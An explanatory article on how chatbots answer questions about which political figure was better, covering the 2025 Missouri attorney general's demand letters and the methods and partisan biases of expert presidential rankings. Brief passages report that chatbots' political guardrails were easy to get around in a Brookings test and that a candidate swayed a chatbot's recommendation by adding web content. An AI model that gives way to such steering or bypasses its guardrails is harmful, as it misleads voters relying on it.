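# How language models should answer questions about which political figure was better

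## What are people asking when they ask a chatbot which president was better?

A comparative evaluative question asks which of two or more people was better or worse, overall or in some respect. Examples include "Was Reagan a better president than Carter?" and a request to rank the last five presidents. Answering requires facts, such as what a president signed, said or failed to do, and a judgment about how much each fact should count. People now ask chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini such questions, and in July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded internal records from four technology companies over chatbots' answers to one of them.

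### The Missouri case

On 23 June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group that looks for political bias in technology products, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Donald Trump last. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put Trump first. Microsoft's Copilot would not answer.

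On 9 July Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, published by his office, gave the prompt as "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". It called the prompt a "straightforward historical question" and the answers "deeply misleading". It cited Trump's record on Israel as evidence, chiefly the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements between Israel and several Arab states.

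In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) asked whether the company had ever designed or coached its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that they did so. Bailey also requested all documents on suppressing or down-ranking inputs to produce a curated answer, and on the training data, weighting or design behind Trump's low ranking. Bailey described the request as "voluntary compliance" but invoked the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer-protection law against false advertising and deception. Bailey's theory was that a company misleads its customers if it advertises a neutral chatbot and supplies a slanted one. Bailey added that such a company might lose its immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

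Bailey wrote to Microsoft that Copilot had rated Trump "dead last", but in the campaign group's test he cited, Copilot was the only chatbot that refused to rank anybody. Refusing did not keep Microsoft out of the dispute. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that xAI had received no letter.

Critics replied that the state should not interfere with the ranking. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not use the threat of an investigation to change how a private company's product ranks the president. The nearest precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of coercing insurers into dropping it.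 Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School thought the fraud theory absurd, but thought companies might appease officials anyway. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* (Brown, 2025) argued that Section 230 was irrelevant. A company is liable for content it creates if that content breaks a law, but an opinion does not break the law by displeasing an attorney general, however the company advertises it.

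The demand seems to have had no public result. The free-speech organization FIRE wrote in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed. FIRE thought the threat must have put pressure on OpenAI to revise its chatbot's answers, but offered no evidence that OpenAI did so. As of June 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, listed no step after the letters. By then Bailey had left to become co-deputy director of the FBI. The Missouri Governor's Office, in *Governor Kehoe Announces Catherine L. Hanaway as Missouri's Next Attorney General*, set the handover for 8 September 2025.

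### What "regarding antisemitism" leaves open

A reader can look up the answer to a straightforward historical question, such as what year the embassy moved. The Missouri prompt names a criterion for judging the presidents, but that criterion has at least four readings, and which president was better depends on the reading.

The question may be about policy toward Israel. Bailey's evidence was nearly all of this sort, and Grok and DeepSeek cited the embassy and the Abraham Accords when they put Trump first. The question may also be about what a president personally said and did. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency put the question to ChatGPT for a report that the Forward carried as *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*. ChatGPT cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" against bankers, and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are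 disloyal. Someone could also judge presidents by their appointments, such as whom they chose as the State Department's special envoy on antisemitism and how soon.

The last reading is how many antisemitic incidents occurred during a president's term. MRC Free Speech America objected that ChatGPT and Meta AI had put Joe Biden first although the Anti-Defamation League's annual count rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024. Biden does badly by that measure, but a count of incidents is weak evidence of what a president caused, and the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza fell within his term.

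Chatbots can disagree without inventing anything, because even an agreed fact can count for or against a president. Meta AI marked Trump down for "overreach", citing his threat to strip Harvard of its tax-exempt status over allegations of antisemitism, while DeepSeek credited him for an executive order extending civil-rights protections to Jewish students. Gemini faulted Trump for his remarks after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, but DeepSeek cited his response to the same rally as a strong condemnation of antisemitism.

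The chatbots' answers may also have been based on different records. According to the chatbots themselves, ChatGPT's training data ended in October 2023, well before Trump's second term, and Grok's ended in February 2025, just after it began. Some could search the web for more recent information, but others did not. The group published only one round of answers to one wording of the question, which is weak evidence of a consistent tendency in any chatbot.

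Ranking presidents is a matter of fact once someone has fixed a narrow enough criterion, such as the number of incidents in one organization's count. Brown therefore went a little too far in concluding that no "best president" question has an objective answer on any matter, since the answer depends on the values of whoever gives it. Values affect the choice of criterion, which the Missouri prompt left to the chatbot.

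### How the questions differ

Some questions of this kind are less open than Missouri's, or open in a different way. Four features most affect what a good answer can look like.

| Feature | Variants, with an example of each |
|---|---|
| Scope | Overall: "Who was the better president, Carter or Reagan?" By a named criterion: "Who managed inflation better, Carter or Reagan?" |
| Standing of the figures | Long dead: Lincoln or Andrew Johnson. Recent: George W. Bush or Obama. Serving: Trump or a predecessor. Candidates: two people in a primary. |
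| Survey evidence | Well surveyed: Truman or Eisenhower. Not surveyed: two would-be state legislators. |
| Format | Free: "How do Clinton and Obama compare?" Forced: "Rank the last five presidents", or "Answer in one word". |

A chatbot's answer can depend on the scope of the question. In June 2025, Grok ranked Trump first on antisemitism. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025) reports that three weeks later the same campaign group asked seven chatbots for a one-word answer on whether Trump was a good president, and Grok answered "No". The format had also changed, so scope may not explain the whole difference. Still, a chatbot can rate someone highly in one respect and poorly overall without contradicting itself.

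The answers in that test also varied with the figure's standing. On Abraham Lincoln, five of the seven chatbots answered "Yes", DeepSeek answered "Great" and only Meta AI avoided a verdict, answering "Controversial". On Trump, three said "No" and the other four used words like "subjective" and "divisive". Some of the arguments about Lincoln are now settled, and nobody will vote for or against him again, whereas a verdict on a serving president or a candidate is part of a current political contest.

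Survey evidence gives a chatbot something to report besides its own judgment. Historians and political scientists have rated the US presidents many times. Nobody does this for state legislative candidates, and a chatbot's answer about them may depend on whatever the candidates last put online. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes a Democratic primary in Missouri in which a chatbot, asked whom voters should support, recommended Tanya Lakins for her focus on small businesses. Her opponent, Dustin Lloyd, then added a question-and-answer page to his campaign website, and the chatbot switched to Lloyd. Caucus AI, a company that studies how chatbots present politicians, found that new text on Wikipedia could reach a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

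Asking for a one-word answer leaves little room for qualifications. In the one-word test, Meta AI followed its "No" on Trump with a short explanation that the matter depends on individual perspectives and priorities, which nearly retracts the "No". ChatGPT answered "No" for Trump and "complex" for Mao Zedong. NewsBusters took such contrasts as proof that chatbots think worse of Trump than of mass murderers, but "complex" avoids the question, so it can't be compared with "No" as a judgment. The fault may be that ChatGPT answered plainly about one leader and dodged the question about the other. Ranked lists have a similar effect because someone has to come first. Meta AI put Biden first on antisemitism while admitting that its search results held "no direct information" on his stance.

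### Verdict, report of views, declining

A chatbot can respond to any of these questions in three ways. Take "Who was the better president, Carter or Reagan?"

In a verdict, the model itself says who was better or worse. For example, it might say, "Reagan was the better president. Inflation fell and relations with Moscow thawed during his two terms, and Carter had no success on that scale." An answer that preferred Carter, citing the Camp David Accords in his favor and the Iran-Contra affair against Reagan, would also be a verdict.

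In a report of views, the model describes how experts and the public judge the figures, and how their opinions divide, without taking a side: "Surveys of historians and political scientists usually rank Reagan above Carter, though Republican respondents rate Reagan much higher than Democratic ones do. The public also looks back more favorably on Reagan's presidency, again with a partisan gap."

Declining means leaving all or part of the comparison unanswered, whether or not the model offers other help. For example, a model might reply, "I'd rather not pick one, because the choice depends on what you want from a president. I can go through what each did about inflation, the Soviet Union and the Middle East, if that would be useful."

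Real answers often mix these. A model may decline the overall comparison but still give a verdict on a narrow criterion, which is often sensible. Other mixtures are less obvious. In the Missouri test, Gemini wrote of statements "perceived as" downplaying white supremacist antisemitism, as if only reporting other people's views. It then ranked Trump fifth, which is a verdict however the surrounding sentences are worded. An answer can also imply a conclusion without stating it by citing only one president's critics, and few readers will miss the implication.

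### Where a chatbot's default answer comes from

Left to itself, with no special request from the user, a chatbot tends toward one of these responses. That default behavior has several sources.

A model's answer depends first on its training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of news, books, web pages and other writing, and it picks up opinions along with grammar. If most of the training text about a president is hostile, the model becomes more likely to produce hostile sentences about that president. Dan Schneider of MRC Free Speech America blamed this stage for the answers about Trump, saying, "Garbage in, garbage out." Training text is unlikely to be the only cause, since among models that learned from much the same public internet, some ranked Trump first and others ranked him last.

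Developers then train the model on preferred answers. People or other models compare several replies to the same prompt and mark the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like it. If the graders prefer a survey of opinion to a blunt verdict on Carter and Reagan, the model will also survey opinion when asked about pairs of presidents it never saw in training. Many developers also write guidelines for how the model should handle contested politics and use them to guide this training. Some publish their guidelines, and governments have begun to make demands of their own.

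The operator's instructions come last. An operator is the business that builds a product on the model, and it can give the model instructions before every conversation, usually without the user seeing them. A school might tell the model never to compare living politicians, while a partisan website might tell it to take sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used political quizzes to test seven chatbots, two of them more overtly political than the rest. Most had guardrails against taking sides, but these were easy to get around except in Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A chatbot that searches the web also draws on new pages for each answer, which is how Lloyd's website came to matter.

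A model's default answer reaches everyone who uses the product. Caucus AI estimated in 2026 that at least 16 million US voters were getting election information from AI, including AI-written answers on search pages. The company benefits from a high estimate, but the order of magnitude is believable. Forty history teachers would give their classes somewhat different opinions of Reagan, which the students could then argue about, whereas one model gives all those students answers that differ in wording but mostly lean the same way. When the developer changes the model's training or rules, that lean shifts for all of them at once, and few would be able to notice.

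## Who is surveyed in expert presidential rankings, and how is the list made?

To make an expert presidential ranking, organizers send a questionnaire asking people who study the presidency to score every president. The organizers then average the scores and sort the averages from highest to lowest. A chatbot that answers "historians rank Truman sixth" is repeating the result of one such survey. Truman's place depends on whom the organizers invited, who replied, and how the organizers turned the replies into a list.

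### The main surveys

The Harvard historian Arthur M. Schlesinger Sr. began the practice with a poll of historians that Life magazine published in 1948. The respondents sorted the presidents into five categories, from great to failure, and Lincoln was the only one every respondent called great. Schlesinger ran a second poll in 1962, and his son, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., ran another in 1996 that included two Democratic politicians, Mario Cuomo and Paul Simon. In *The Best and Worst Presidents*, a column in the conservative American Spectator, Kengor accuses the organizers of such polls of stacking the panels with a few dozen like-minded left-wing academics.

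Life's 1948 list still circulates. Mesa's *Americans rank best recent presidents* (2026) notes that Trump posted a tier list of presidents on social media in August 2026. *Experts say Trump is "easily the worst president in U.S. history"* (2026), from the local news site NJTODAY.NET, quotes Mike Rothschild, an expert on conspiracy theories, who identified Trump's list as the 1948 chart with Trump's name added at the top and the Democrats he dislikes at the bottom.

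The Siena College Research Institute in New York State has polled scholars seven times since 1982. Respondents score each president on twenty attributes, abilities and accomplishments, which count equally toward the total (Siena College Research Institute, *American Presidents*, 2022). Rating all 45 presidents takes 900 scores, though the questionnaire lets respondents leave a space blank if they have no opinion (Siena College Research Institute, 2022). Siena does not ask respondents about their politics.

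C-SPAN, the cable network that broadcasts Congress, ran its first survey in 2000 and repeated it after changes of administration in 2009, 2017 and 2021. It finds participants through databases of its own programs, published research and its academic advisers, according to the methodology reprinted in Charleston Daily's *New 2021 Presidential Ranking Survey ranks the quality of all former presidents* (2021). It invites "other professional observers of the presidency" as well as historians. In 2021 the advisers were three scholars who had been involved since the first survey and a new one, Amity Shlaes, who chairs the Calvin Coolidge Foundation. C-SPAN (2021) said the survey had become more diverse in race, gender, age and philosophy. But the number of participants had also risen from 91 to 142 since 2017, so a president's rank could change even if no historian changed their mind. Smithsonian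 magazine cited the changing list of scholars when it called the ranking neither definitive nor scientific.

The Presidential Greatness Project has a clearer rule for choosing respondents. In 2014, its directors, the political scientists Brandon Rottinghaus and Justin Vaughn, first invited every member of the American Political Science Association's section on the presidency. They contacted 320 political scientists for the 2018 round, according to Butler Eagle's *Trump last in president ranking*. Rottinghaus and Vaughn (2024) explain in *Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey* that for the latest round they added scholars who had recently published peer-reviewed research on the presidency. Respondents give each president a single score for overall greatness, from 0 (failure) through 50 (average) to 100 (great).

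In 2000, the Federalist Society, an organization of conservatives and libertarians interested in law, worked with the Wall Street Journal on a survey meant to estimate what scholars would think of the presidents if their politics matched the country's. *Rating the Presidents of the United States, 1789-2000* (Lindgren, 2000) describes how six scholars, two each from history, political science and law, drew up lists of experts with about as many on the left as on the right. All six also appear among the respondents. Lindgren collected no data on the respondents' politics, so he could balance only the invitations. He suspected that the historians and political scientists were slightly more liberal than the law professors.

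PragerU, a conservative media organization that makes educational videos and is not a university, published its first ranking in December 2025. Its *Presidential Rankings Survey* aims to include "voices and viewpoints that are often ignored". The participants came from history, law, government, media and politics, and included the Princeton professor Allen Guelzo, the law professor John Yoo and Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to The Washington Times (2025).

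| Survey | People asked | Replies | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger Sr., 1948 | Historians | 55 | Five categories |
| Schlesinger Sr., 1962 | Historians | 75 | Five categories |
| Schlesinger Jr., 1996 | Historians and two politicians | 32 | Five categories |
| Federalist Society and Wall Street Journal, 2000 | Historians, political scientists and law professors | 78 (59% of those invited) | 1 to 5 |
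| Greatness Project, 2014 | Political scientists who study the presidency | 162 of 391 (41%) | 0 to 100 |
| C-SPAN, 2021 | Historians and other observers of the presidency | 142 | 1 to 10, on ten qualities |
| Siena, 2022 | Historians, political scientists and other presidential scholars | 141 | 1 to 5, in twenty categories |
| Greatness Project, 2024 | Political scientists and other recently published scholars | 154 of 525 (29%) | 0 to 100 |
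| PragerU, 2025 | Scholars, lawyers, politicians and media figures | 155 of 535 (29%) | 0 to 10 |

As of late 2026, the surveys in the table seem to be the latest from Siena, C-SPAN and the Greatness Project. C-SPAN postponed the round it had planned for 2025, saying that ranking presidents just as a former one returned to office would be punditry and not history. None of these lists therefore covers Trump's second term. The academic ratings of Biden also predate the end of his term. Siena's respondents judged him after about a year in office, and the Greatness Project's did so at the end of 2023, more than a year before he left.

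### Who counts as an expert

The Greatness Project ranked Barack Obama 7th and PragerU ranked him 38th, although the two surveys had almost the same number of replies and the same response rate. Readers can learn very little about a list like this from the number of respondents. Pollsters can state a margin of error for a poll of voters because they try to draw a sample that resembles the electorate. Nobody has a register of presidential experts to sample from, so each organizer has to decide who counts as an expert, and that decision can change a president's rank by thirty places.

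About seven in ten of the people invited to the 2024 Greatness Project survey sent no usable reply. They may have been busy or thought the exercise silly. Their ratings might have been much like those of the people who answered, but we can't tell from the published figures. The response rate in 2000 was better, at 59%, but with 78 respondents, a few more replies could still have changed the order in the middle of the ranking.

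Rankings also vary by academic discipline. In the 2000 survey, Lindgren found that law professors ranked Ronald Reagan 5th, political scientists 8th and historians 13th. Law professors ranked Lyndon Johnson 23rd, while the other two groups ranked him 14th. Politics probably explains some of this, since the law professors were the most politically balanced group. But some of the differences seem to come from the disciplines themselves. Law professors rated Ulysses Grant higher than political scientists did, which Lindgren connected with the civil rights laws of Grant's presidency and the Fifteenth Amendment, which gave Black men the vote.

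Even well-credentialed respondents are experts on only some of the presidents they rank. The historian Robert Ferrell, who had written more than a dozen books on the presidency, told Lindgren that someone with such a record would "almost have to guess" about some presidents. Lindgren thought most scholars probably rate presidents like Grant, Calvin Coolidge and Warren Harding on received wisdom. The political scientists in the 2014 Greatness Project survey said they knew most about Obama, George W. Bush and Bill Clinton, and least about Millard Fillmore and Franklin Pierce. So experts agree that Pierce was a bad president partly because they have read the same few books about him, or the earlier rankings.

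The surveys also share respondents, so a chatbot that cites five surveys is not citing five independent groups. Kengor took part in both the C-SPAN and PragerU surveys, Shlaes advised C-SPAN and answered PragerU, and Yoo answered both the Federalist Society's questionnaire in 2000 and PragerU's 25 years later.

### How ratings become ranks

A rating is a score on a scale, and a rank is a president's place once the organizers put the average ratings in order. Ranks don't show the distances between the averages, which are very uneven in presidential surveys.

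In the 2024 table by Rottinghaus and Vaughn, places 13 to 19 belong to John Adams, Biden, Woodrow Wilson, Reagan, Grant, James Monroe and George H. W. Bush. About 4 points out of 100 separate the seven, from 62.66 for Adams and Biden to 58.54 for Bush. By comparison, almost 12 points separate George Washington in 3rd place from Theodore Roosevelt in 4th. A higher rank can therefore reflect a small or a large difference in score. Biden ranks above Reagan by about one point, while Lincoln ranks above James Buchanan by 77.

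Small gaps in score can also make news. When the University of Houston (2024) announced the results, it reported that Franklin Roosevelt, who scored half a point higher than Washington, had passed him to become the second-greatest president.

An average also doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. In the 2000 survey, Clinton and Martin Van Buren both averaged 2.77 out of 5 and were ranked next to each other. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual ratings typically lie from the average, was 0.61 for Van Buren and 1.11 for Clinton. Most respondents thought Van Buren was about average, while Clinton's high and low ratings offset each other, so the same score calls for a different answer when someone asks what experts think of Clinton. In the 2024 survey, Trump had a lower average than Buchanan but received at least one 100, while no respondent gave Buchanan more than 64.

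The standard deviation also allows a rough estimate of how secure a president's place is. Reagan came 8th in 2000 with an average of 3.81 and a standard deviation of 1.08. Dividing 1.08 by the square root of 78, the number of respondents, gives about 0.12, which is how much his average would typically shift if a similar panel had answered instead. Everyone from Andrew Jackson in 6th place to Wilson in 11th had an average within twice that distance of Reagan's. The real uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats the respondents as a random draw from a larger body of scholars, and they were not.

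Organizers who use categories must also decide how many points each is worth. Schlesinger Jr. placed "failure" three points below the category above it, although the other categories were one point apart. Suppose half the panel calls a president near great and the other half calls him a failure. On an even scale from 0 to 4, he averages 1.5, ahead of a president everyone calls below average, who gets 1. With failure at minus 2, he averages 0.5 and falls behind. This scoring therefore hurts presidents who divide opinion. Lindgren calculated that Reagan, 25th in the 1996 poll, would have come 20th on an even scale. He also found arithmetic errors, such as a category worth two points for some presidents and one for most.

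Finally, a president's rank can change because the list gets longer. Buchanan was last of 43 in the first Greatness Project survey and 44th of 45 in 2024. Biden had been added above him and Trump below, so Rottinghaus and Vaughn record him as down one place even though he was no longer last. For the same reason, "30th" means something different in a list of 39 presidents than in a list of 45.

Errors in the 2024 report are another reason not to rely on decimals. Lincoln's average is 95.03 in the text and 93.87 in the table. Rottinghaus and Vaughn report that 170 respondents named Trump as polarizing, but their survey had 154 usable replies. Their table of missing answers appears to count between 166 and 195 ratings for each president, and the University of Houston described "nearly 200 responses". Most likely, some of these figures include people left out of the 154. Rottinghaus and Vaughn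 also write that Obama has risen from 16th in their first survey, but he was 18th in the published results of that survey. Lincoln ranks first with either average, but Obama's lead over Dwight Eisenhower is 0.07 points, which is too small to rely on.

### What changes with PragerU's respondents

PragerU asked people to judge each president within the circumstances of the time and to keep four principles in mind, including adherence to the Constitution. It let them decide how much weight to give each principle. The resulting ranking resembles the academic lists at the very top but differs sharply below that.

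| President | C-SPAN 2021 (of 44) | Siena 2022 (of 45) | Greatness Project 2024 (of 45) | Federalist Society and WSJ 2000 (of 39) | PragerU 2025 (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lincoln | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reagan | 9 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Coolidge | 24 | 32 | 34 | 25 | 4 |
| Eisenhower | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Franklin Roosevelt | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Wilson | 13 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 37 |
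| Obama | 10 | 11 | 7 | not yet president | 38 |
| Carter | 26 | 24 | 22 | 30 | 39 |
| Buchanan | 44 | 44 | 44 | 39 | 41 |
| Biden | not yet rated | 19 | 14 | not yet president | 42 |
| Trump | 41 | 43 | 45 | not yet president | left out |

PragerU left Trump out because his time in office was not over, which is a defensible rule and close to C-SPAN's reason for waiting. But it means the list can't be compared with the academic ones on the president people argue about most. Timing may explain part of the gap over Biden, since PragerU's respondents had seen his whole term, but it can hardly explain the difference between 14th and last.

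The respondents to PragerU's survey leaned conservative, although PragerU says it wanted a "more balanced picture" than the left-leaning rankings offered. Kengor, who likes the results, grants the slant, and PragerU's Richard Lim told viewers that the group was "overwhelmingly pro-American" and believed in the country's founding principles. The survey is good evidence of how prominent conservatives judge the presidents. The 2000 survey, despite its age, is a better guide to what scholars would think if left and right were equally represented among them. It supports part of the conservative complaint, because Reagan came 8th there after coming 25th in Schlesinger's poll four years earlier. It gives PragerU little support on Coolidge and Franklin Roosevelt, who came 25th and 3rd. The law professors, whom Lindgren believed to be split twelve to eleven between right and left, still put Roosevelt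 4th. Apart from Reagan, the 2000 order was close to Schlesinger's. The correlation between the two sets of ranks was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders.

A middling place on PragerU's list can hide disagreement among respondents, as Clinton's ranking did in 2000. The Washington Times quoted one respondent who rated Roosevelt "average" because he deserved a high mark for the war and a low one for the economy. His 20th place may also reflect disagreement among the other respondents.

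Some placements barely change from survey to survey in the table, whoever the respondents are. Washington and Lincoln are always in the top three, and Thomas Jefferson, Theodore Roosevelt and Eisenhower are always in the top ten. Buchanan is always last or second to last, and Andrew Johnson is always in the bottom four. A 2010 University of London survey of 47 British specialists gave similar results, with Franklin Roosevelt, Lincoln and Washington at the top and Buchanan at the bottom. A chatbot can therefore say with great confidence that historians rate Lincoln far above Buchanan, whichever survey is in its training data.

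A president's placement can remain unstable long after he leaves office. Coolidge left in 1929 and Wilson in 1921, but their placements differ by twenty places or more between surveys. Both men stand for a position on how much the federal government should do, which people still dispute. Recent presidents' placements also shift. C-SPAN's adviser Richard Norton Smith observed that living presidents move around far more than those at the top and bottom, and George W. Bush climbed from 36th to 29th in twelve years of C-SPAN surveys. Even a placement that today's experts agree on may change. Schlesinger's historians put Grant 28th of 29 in 1948, and the Greatness Project had him 17th in 2024. Andrew Johnson fell from a middling 19th to the bottom three.

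### Prime ministers

Academics have rated prime ministers in much the same way, though less often. In Britain, the University of Leeds and the pollster MORI asked 258 specialists in 2004 to score twentieth-century prime ministers from 0 to 10. The 139 who replied put Clement Attlee first and Winston Churchill second. In Canada, the expert rankings in Maclean's magazine have kept the same three men at the top, Mackenzie King, John A. Macdonald and Wilfrid Laurier, but have changed their order. Australian scholars usually favor John Curtin, who led the country for most of the Pacific war. There are fewer of these surveys than American ones, so it is harder to tell whether different respondents would change the result. Prime ministers are also harder to compare with one another than presidents are, because they can lose office whenever their party or parliament withdraws its support, and their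 terms run from a few weeks to more than two decades. Raters therefore more often have to judge someone who served very briefly, like William Henry Harrison, who died after a month as president.

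## How much does the experts' own party matter?

Rottinghaus and Vaughn report on the Greatness Project's website that the 154 scholars who answered the 2024 survey included 95 Democrats, 15 Republicans and 44 independents or others. By ideology, 98 were liberal, 36 moderate and 20 conservative. A reader may wonder whether a list puts Biden above Reagan because of the presidents' records or the panel's politics. The experts' party determines the order of some pairs of presidents but makes no difference to others.

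### Ratings by party

Rottinghaus and Vaughn published each president's average rating separately for each group of respondents.

| President | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 94.73 | 94.31 | 91.48 |
| Buchanan | 16.33 | 14.50 | 18.34 |
| Reagan | 58.64 | 80.56 | 62.65 |
| Obama | 77.57 | 61.56 | 68.87 |
| Biden | 66.88 | 47.69 | 57.00 |
| Trump | 6.66 | 31.38 | 13.96 |

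Democratic and Republican experts agree almost exactly about Lincoln and Buchanan. Their scores differ by 16 points for Obama, 19 for Biden, 22 for Reagan and 25 for Trump. Republicans rank Reagan 5th and Biden 30th, while Democrats rank Reagan 18th and Biden 13th. They disagree more about Trump's score than his rank. Republicans rank him 41st of 45, ahead of only William Henry Harrison, Pierce, Andrew Johnson and Buchanan.

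Rottinghaus and Vaughn write that partisanship doesn't tend to make "a major difference overall". That is fair for the list as a whole but not for most of the recent presidents. Clinton is an exception, with 68 points from Republican experts and 67 from Democratic ones. Experts sometimes rate older presidents from their own party lower than the other party's experts do. Republican experts rate Grant, a Republican, 14 points lower than Democratic experts do, and they rate Andrew Jackson, the first Democratic president, 12 points higher. The parties have changed so much since the nineteenth century that a modern Republican has little reason to feel loyal to Grant.

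The averages in the Republican column come from very few people. Probably 16 Republicans gave ratings, rather than 15, because every average is a multiple of 1/16, allowing for rounding. With either number, one unusual respondent can move an average by several points.

### The shared-party effect

Two groups of experts can differ on a president because one group tends to give higher scores. In 2024 the Republican experts gave 31 of the 45 presidents a higher average than the Democratic experts did, so this tendency may explain part of the 22-point gap on Reagan.

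*Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era* (Rottinghaus, Eady and Vaughn, 2020) dealt with this problem in the 2018 round of the survey by comparing each expert's ratings of one party's presidents with the same expert's ratings of the other's. This was possible because nearly every expert rates presidents of both parties. Suppose one Democratic expert gives Democratic presidents 60 on average and Republican presidents 50, and a harsher Democratic expert gives them 40 and 30. Both favor their own party by 10 points, so the second expert's harshness doesn't affect the comparison.

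Their regression, a statistical method for estimating several influences at once, therefore gives each expert their own baseline. It also accounts for eight facts about each president that researchers often use to predict greatness ratings: economic growth, years in office, years at war, whether the country won a war, whether the president was a war hero, scandal, assassination, and a score for intellectual brilliance. It then estimates the shared-party effect, which is how many more points an expert gives a president of the expert's own party, other things equal.

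Rottinghaus, Eady and Vaughn report in the paper's online appendix that the effect was 3.6 points for all presidents (likely range about 2 to 5, allowing for sampling error) and 7.7 points for post-war ones (about 5 to 10). Experts also considered post-war presidents of their own party slightly less polarizing.

The influence of party and ideology is slight on a 100-point scale, as the paper's abstract says, but small differences can change the rankings where presidents' ratings are close together. A typical Republican expert rates a post-war Republican president 7.7 points higher than a typical Democratic expert does. Adding that much to George H. W. Bush's rating in the 2024 table would lift him from 19th to 13th. The Republican expert also rates a post-war Democrat lower by the same amount, so the two experts differ by about 15 points when comparing a post-war Republican with a post-war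 Democrat.

A weakness of the regression is that it includes a baseline for each expert but not for each president. If the Democratic presidents were better or worse in some way that the eight facts miss, part of that difference would be counted in the shared-party effect, because most of the experts were Democrats. The eight facts also look like unreliable controls. Assassination is associated with 27 extra points in the model for all presidents but 28 fewer in the post-war model, where Kennedy is the only president who was assassinated.

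The 2024 averages allow a rough check that avoids the problem. Democratic experts gave the seven post-war Democratic presidents, from Truman to Biden, an average of about 70 and the seven Republicans, from Eisenhower to Trump, about 44, a gap of 26 points. Republican experts also rated the Democrats higher, but only by 2.5 points. If party loyalty is equally strong on both sides, it widens the first gap and narrows the second by the same amount, so it accounts for half the difference between them, or about 12 points. That leaves a preference of about 14 points for the Democratic presidents that experts of both parties share. Without Trump, party loyalty accounts for 11 points and the shared preference is 9.

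The shared-party effect in 2024 may have been larger than the 7.7 points from 2018, but there were too few Republicans to be confident of the difference. The preference that academics of both parties share is harder to interpret, because it could reflect better performance or standards they have in common.

### Academics compared with C-SPAN viewers

In 2011 the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon published a stronger charge of bias. They studied the presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush and found that academics rank the Democrats ten places higher on average than the Republicans, according to their abstract, which the political scientist John Sides quoted in Washington Monthly. Uscinski told The Washington Times (2011) that Democrats outnumbered Republicans eight to one among the political scientists and historians he worked with, and that Reagan suffered most.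 The newspaper reported the ten places as the gap between academics and the public, but according to the abstract they are the gap between Democratic and Republican presidents in the academics' own rankings.

A gap like that could reflect bias, real differences in performance, or both. The period has seven Democrats and twelve Republicans, and there is no reason to expect two such small groups to have been equally good at the job. In the 2024 party ratings, Republican respondents ranked the seven Democrats about seven places higher on average than the twelve Republicans, and Democratic respondents ranked them about fifteen places higher. Loyalty to one's own party therefore can't account for the whole ten-place gap, though it may well account for some of it. A critic could still answer that Republican academics have absorbed their colleagues' standards.

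The historian Joan Hoff gave the newspaper another explanation: "It's not politics, it's war." In her view, Wilson, Franklin Roosevelt and Truman rank high because they happened to be in office during major wars. The 2018 regression gives this little support, since each additional year at war went with a rating one to three points lower, other things equal. But its controls are unreliable, as described above, and it is weak evidence about three individual presidents.

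Uscinski and Simon's other comparison is more useful because it looks at how different groups rated the same presidents. C-SPAN let its viewers fill in the same survey as its academics, and the academics favored Democratic presidents more than the viewers did. Since both groups were judging the same records, the records alone can't explain the difference.

But the two groups differ in more than party. Sides, who was ready to believe that experts are biased, thought viewers might also have different ideas about what powers a president has, or about particular episodes in history. The viewers also don't represent the general public. Cohen (2018), in *The Historical Memory of American Presidents in the Mass Public*, describes them as probably much better informed than the average voter, and cites earlier work that found their ratings very similar to the experts'. Blessing (2011), in *Reflections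 on the Findings of Uscinski and Simon*, agreed that historians' personal and political biases affect their rankings. That seems right, but comparing experts with C-SPAN viewers doesn't measure how large the effect is. Comparing Democratic and Republican academics is a better way to measure it, since they have much the same training.

### When the share of Democrats decides the order

Suppose Democrats rate president A above president B by *d* points on average, while Republicans rate B above A by *r* points. If Democrats make up a share *p* of the Democrats and Republicans on a panel, A's lead over B is *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *r*. The two presidents tie when

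*p* = *r* / (*d* + *r*).

This is the break-even share of Democrats on a panel. A leads B when the share is larger and trails when it is smaller.

Democratic experts rated Biden above Reagan by 66.88 − 58.64 = 8.24 points, and Republican experts rated Reagan above Biden by 80.56 − 47.69 = 32.87. The two presidents would tie if Democrats made up 32.87 / (8.24 + 32.87), or about 80%, of the experts from the two parties. In the 2024 survey, Democrats made up 95 of the 110, or 86%, so Biden came out ahead. Even a panel with three Democrats for every Republican would have put Reagan ahead.

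Rottinghaus and Vaughn did not publish break-even shares. Those in the table come from applying the formula to their averages.

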